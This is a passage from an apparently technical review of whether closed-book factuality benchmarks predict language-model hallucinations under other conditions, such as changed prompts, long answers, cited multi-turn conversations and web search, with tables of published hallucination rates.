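Penalizing wrong answers can also reverse the ranking in the closed-book MultiSpanQA results. For every 100 reference items, the joint variant of Chain-of-Verification gave about 42 matched and 42 unmatched items, and the factored variant gave about 46 of each. The factored variant has the higher F1. If one point were subtracted for each unmatched item, both would score zero. At any higher penalty, the joint variant would score higher than the factored one, and an empty list would beat both. However, some of the unmatched items were probably true, and a penalty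 makes each of those grading mistakes lower the score further.

The instructions would also have to change. ListQA sets a minimum number of items, but a prompt could allow any number, state the penalty and ask whether the list is complete. The tester could score the reply about completeness as one more statement. "Belgium and France, and at least one other country that I can't name" would then earn credit for the true statement that the list is incomplete, while "Belgium and France, and no others" would lose L points for the false statement that it is complete.

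## How far closed-book scores predict false statements in other uses

If a chatbot gives false answers to 20% of the questions in a closed-book test, a lawyer who asks it for precedents can't assume that 20% of its statements will be false. The lawyer's request differs from the test in wording, subject and length, and the chatbot may search the web before it replies. Researchers have varied each of these conditions, though usually in separate studies with different models.

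### Changing the prompt

A model's average score usually changes little when a tester alters the prompt, but many of its individual answers change. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, tested 16 open models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They shuffled the answer options or the worked examples, or had a program paraphrase the text, and recorded the model's choice each time. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat had an average accuracy of 34.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points across prompts, but it changed its choice at least once on 60.5% of the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy but changed its choice on 31.0%.

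A question counts if even one prompt leads to a different choice, so testing more prompts can only raise these figures. Ganesh and colleagues also used a measure without this problem, calling a model consistent on a question if two randomly chosen prompts had at least an 80% chance of producing the same choice. A model that switches between two options must choose one of them at least about 89% of the time to meet this threshold. Accuracy on Med-HALT and on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, was typically 25–30%, but the models were consistently correct on only 15–20% of the questions.

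Wrong answers on TruthfulQA were mostly consistent, while those on Med-HALT varied more. On a Med-HALT question about a pregnant woman being tested for Lyme disease, Llama 3 8B Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, while the base model changed its choice when the options were reordered. Asking again would reveal the base model's uncertainty but not the Instruct model's mistake. Four common methods for detecting hallucinations had the same weakness, since their scores separated consistent from inconsistent answers better than correct from incorrect ones.

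The models were older and chose among given options, but Simhi and colleagues saw similar changes in short written answers. The average therefore predicts how a model will do on many similar questions better than it predicts whether any one answer would change if the wording did.

### New questions of the same kind

Closed-book scores predict results on other short factual questions. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generated new questions from Wikipedia passages and compared models' rankings on them with their rankings on older tests. A rank correlation of 1 means two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The correlation with the new questions was 0.84 for SimpleQA and 0.80 for TriviaQA, but only 0.41 for TruthfulQA. Because the questions were new, memorised answers to the older tests can't fully explain the agreement.

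The new questions were easy for most of the models. Of the 24 that Deniz and colleagues tested, 15 scored between 89% and 93%, while the smallest, Gemma 3 1B, scored 46%. The correlations are good evidence that a closed-book test can separate weak models from strong ones, but weaker evidence that it can rank the leading models.

### Other tasks

Models also invent things when they write code, cite papers or justify a conclusion. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 10,923 prompts covering nine tasks. Its programs split most responses into small units, such as single claims or imported software packages, and checked each unit against a source suited to the task.

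GPT-4's hallucination rate was 3% in summaries, 13% in biographies, 63% when it had to count and list the items that met a condition, and 86% on yes-or-no questions that also asked for a justification. The ranking of the models also changed between tasks. GPT-4 ranked second for biographies, the task most like closed-book recall, and eleventh for the yes-or-no questions. RedPajama 3B, a small model, ranked twelfth for biographies and first for the yes-or-no questions.

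The design of the questions may partly explain that reversal. Every number in the prime-number questions was prime, and the correct answer in the other two groups was always "no", so a model could do well just by being biased towards the right word. Biography rankings did correlate positively with rankings on other tasks, but Ravichander and colleagues found that no single task predicted the rest well.

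One reason may be that hallucinations in different tasks have different causes. When models named the wrong college for a US senator, the right one was often in a large web corpus used as a stand-in for the training data. Closed-book questions can reveal this kind of failure. The names of many invented software packages were also in such data, including 21 of 29 for Llama 3 70B. Some of these were the names of files in somebody's own project. The model had apparently copied a real name into a program where it didn't work, and closed-book questions about facts wouldn't detect that.

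None of the nine tasks is a short-answer quiz, so these results don't include a direct correlation with closed-book scores. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

### Longer answers

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, so it needs a different scoring method. Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced an influential one, FActScore, in 2023, and Dhuliawala and colleagues used it to score biographies. As Huang and Lane (2026) explain in *SHAM-Bench*, FActScore breaks a text into "atomic facts" and checks each against Wikipedia. For example, "Conti was an Italian composer born in Rome" contains three: that he was Italian, that he was a composer, and that he was born in Rome. Two are true, so the sentence would score 2/3. The score is a form of precision, so omissions don't lower a biography's score.

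Comparing short and long answers directly requires asking for the same facts both ways, as Ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) did in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. They wrote five questions on each of 600 topics, asked each question separately, and also combined each topic's five questions into one longer request. Sixteen open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered both versions, and nearly all were more accurate on the separate questions.

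For almost every model, the short answer and the longer answer were both right or both wrong for 73–78% of the facts. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If a model gets 45% of the facts right separately and 40% right in the longer answers, the two would agree 51% of the time even if they were unrelated. With 75% agreement, a fact that the model got right separately has a 67% chance of being right in the longer answer, compared with 18% for a fact it got wrong. A short answer is therefore quite useful for predicting whether the same model will get that fact right in a longer text, but in this example a third of the facts it got right separately would be wrong in the longer answer.

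Accuracy in the longer answers fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. The next fact was right 57% of the time after four correct facts in a row and 24% of the time after three wrong ones. Ul Islam and colleagues attribute these patterns to the growing load of the request and to earlier mistakes leading to later ones. But the first fact requested may often have been the best known, and a run of correct answers may mean the model had learned more about that topic. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) also found that the share of correct facts gradually fell as responses got longer.

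### Conversations with cited sources

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, tested conversations that are closer to professional use. They prepared 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After the tested model replied, another language model wrote a follow-up question, and then a second one. The prompts told the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims.

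Fan and colleagues define a hallucination as output that neither the model's parametric knowledge nor the supplied text supports, which is close to Bang and colleagues' definition. To test for this, a judging program searches for each cited source, reads the full text where it can, and counts the claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't fully support it. In programming tasks, a response counts as a hallucination if it tries to install, import or call something that doesn't exist. The table gives hallucination rates in percent.

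| Model | Law | Programming | Medicine | Research | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 46.4 | 36.8 | 72.7 | 79.4 | 58.8 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 33.5 | 32.2 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and search | 35.6 | 15.8 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 25.7 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 33.0 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 30.2 |

These figures differ from the share of statements that are false, because a true medical claim counts as a hallucination if the model attributes it to the wrong guideline. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims that two people had checked, it agreed with them 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The models date from late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

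In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on, partly because models repeated their own mistakes. Depending on the model, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first reply appeared again later. In programming the rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions were about narrower problems.

Reasoning usually lowered the hallucination rate, but more reasoning didn't always lower it further. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with the most. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% across its three settings. More reasoning also led both models to make more claims and cite more sources, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

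The FACTS Leaderboard, by Cheng and colleagues, also reports closed-book results for five of the models. The first two columns of figures are percentages of closed-book questions, and the last is the average hallucination rate on HalluHard without search.

| Model | Correct, closed-book | False, closed-book | HalluHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76 | about 22 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5 | 56 | about 31 | 64.8 |
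| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31 | about 55 | 60.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | about 40 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16 | about 16 | 75.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro answered more than twice as many closed-book questions correctly as Claude Opus 4.5, but their hallucination rates on HalluHard were within two points. GPT-5 mini gave the fewest false answers in the closed-book test because it declined two-thirds of the questions, but it had the highest hallucination rate of the five models in HalluHard's conversations. Five models are too few for a reliable correlation, and their reasoning settings may have differed between the tests. GPT-5 mini, for instance, used only minimal reasoning on HalluHard.

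Hallucination rates themselves are even harder to carry over from one test to another. Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 family had a rate as low as about 1% without web access on LongFact, which tests long answers, mostly on well-documented topics. On HalluHard, the family's lowest rate without search was 64.8%.

They also ran a short-answer test of 350 questions, in which models abstained much more often than in the open-ended conversations. Some questions were about obscure but real things, such as the dimensions of a little-known painting, and others were about invented ones. Models were more likely to abstain when the painting or paper was invented and more likely to give a false answer when it was real but obscure. A closed-book test with only invented subjects could therefore make a model look more cautious than it is.

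Scores on questions based on Wikipedia may also understate how often models hallucinate about subjects Wikipedia doesn't cover. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes that WildHallucinations, a 2024 test of long answers, includes many such subjects. Fan and colleagues cite the test as evidence that models hallucinate more about them.

### Models that can search

A model that searches the web needs fewer facts in its weights, so its closed-book accuracy matters less. In the published scores for the 15 models on the FACTS Leaderboard, closed-book accuracy has a rank correlation of only 0.23 with accuracy using search and 0.28 with accuracy using a supplied document. Giving models the source page in ListQA also changed their order. With only 15 models, either FACTS correlation could easily be due to chance. The FACTS search questions also exclude any that Gemini 2.5 Flash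 could answer without searching, which limits how much the facts in a model's weights can help.

Abstention carries over to search much better. The rank correlation between models' abstention rates on closed-book questions and on search questions is about 0.79. Claude models abstained often in both tests, but the correlation is still about 0.59 without them. For a model with search, the closed-book abstention rate may be more informative than closed-book accuracy, because it suggests how the model will behave when the search finds nothing useful.

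A closed-book test can't measure whether a model chooses good search terms or represents its sources correctly. On HalluHard's research questions, search reduced the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%. But even with search, the cited source failed to support 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of those made by GPT-5.2 with reasoning. This was partly because the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly in that format.

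Search can also make answers less stable. When Ganesh and colleagues gave models passages from Wikipedia, accuracy improved, but paraphrasing a question could change which passage the program retrieved. As a result, some answers that had been consistently wrong varied with the wording.

### The case for closed-book tests

Closed-book tests remain useful because they take little work to run and their results are easy to check. Fan and colleagues' two annotators needed around 10 hours to extract and check the claims in 10 responses, because they had to understand the cited papers first. With short questions, most of the checking happens once, when the test is built. For the FACTS closed-book test, three people verified each question and answer, so a grader only has to compare each new response with a reference answer.

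Closed-book results also don't depend on a search engine. Cheng and colleagues had to give every model the same search tool to make search scores comparable, and those scores could change if the tool or the web pages changed. Search can also hide differences between models. According to Fan and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning and web search reached 95.1% on SimpleQA, where about 3% of the reference answers may be wrong. A better model could hardly score higher, but the same questions without search still show clear differences between models.
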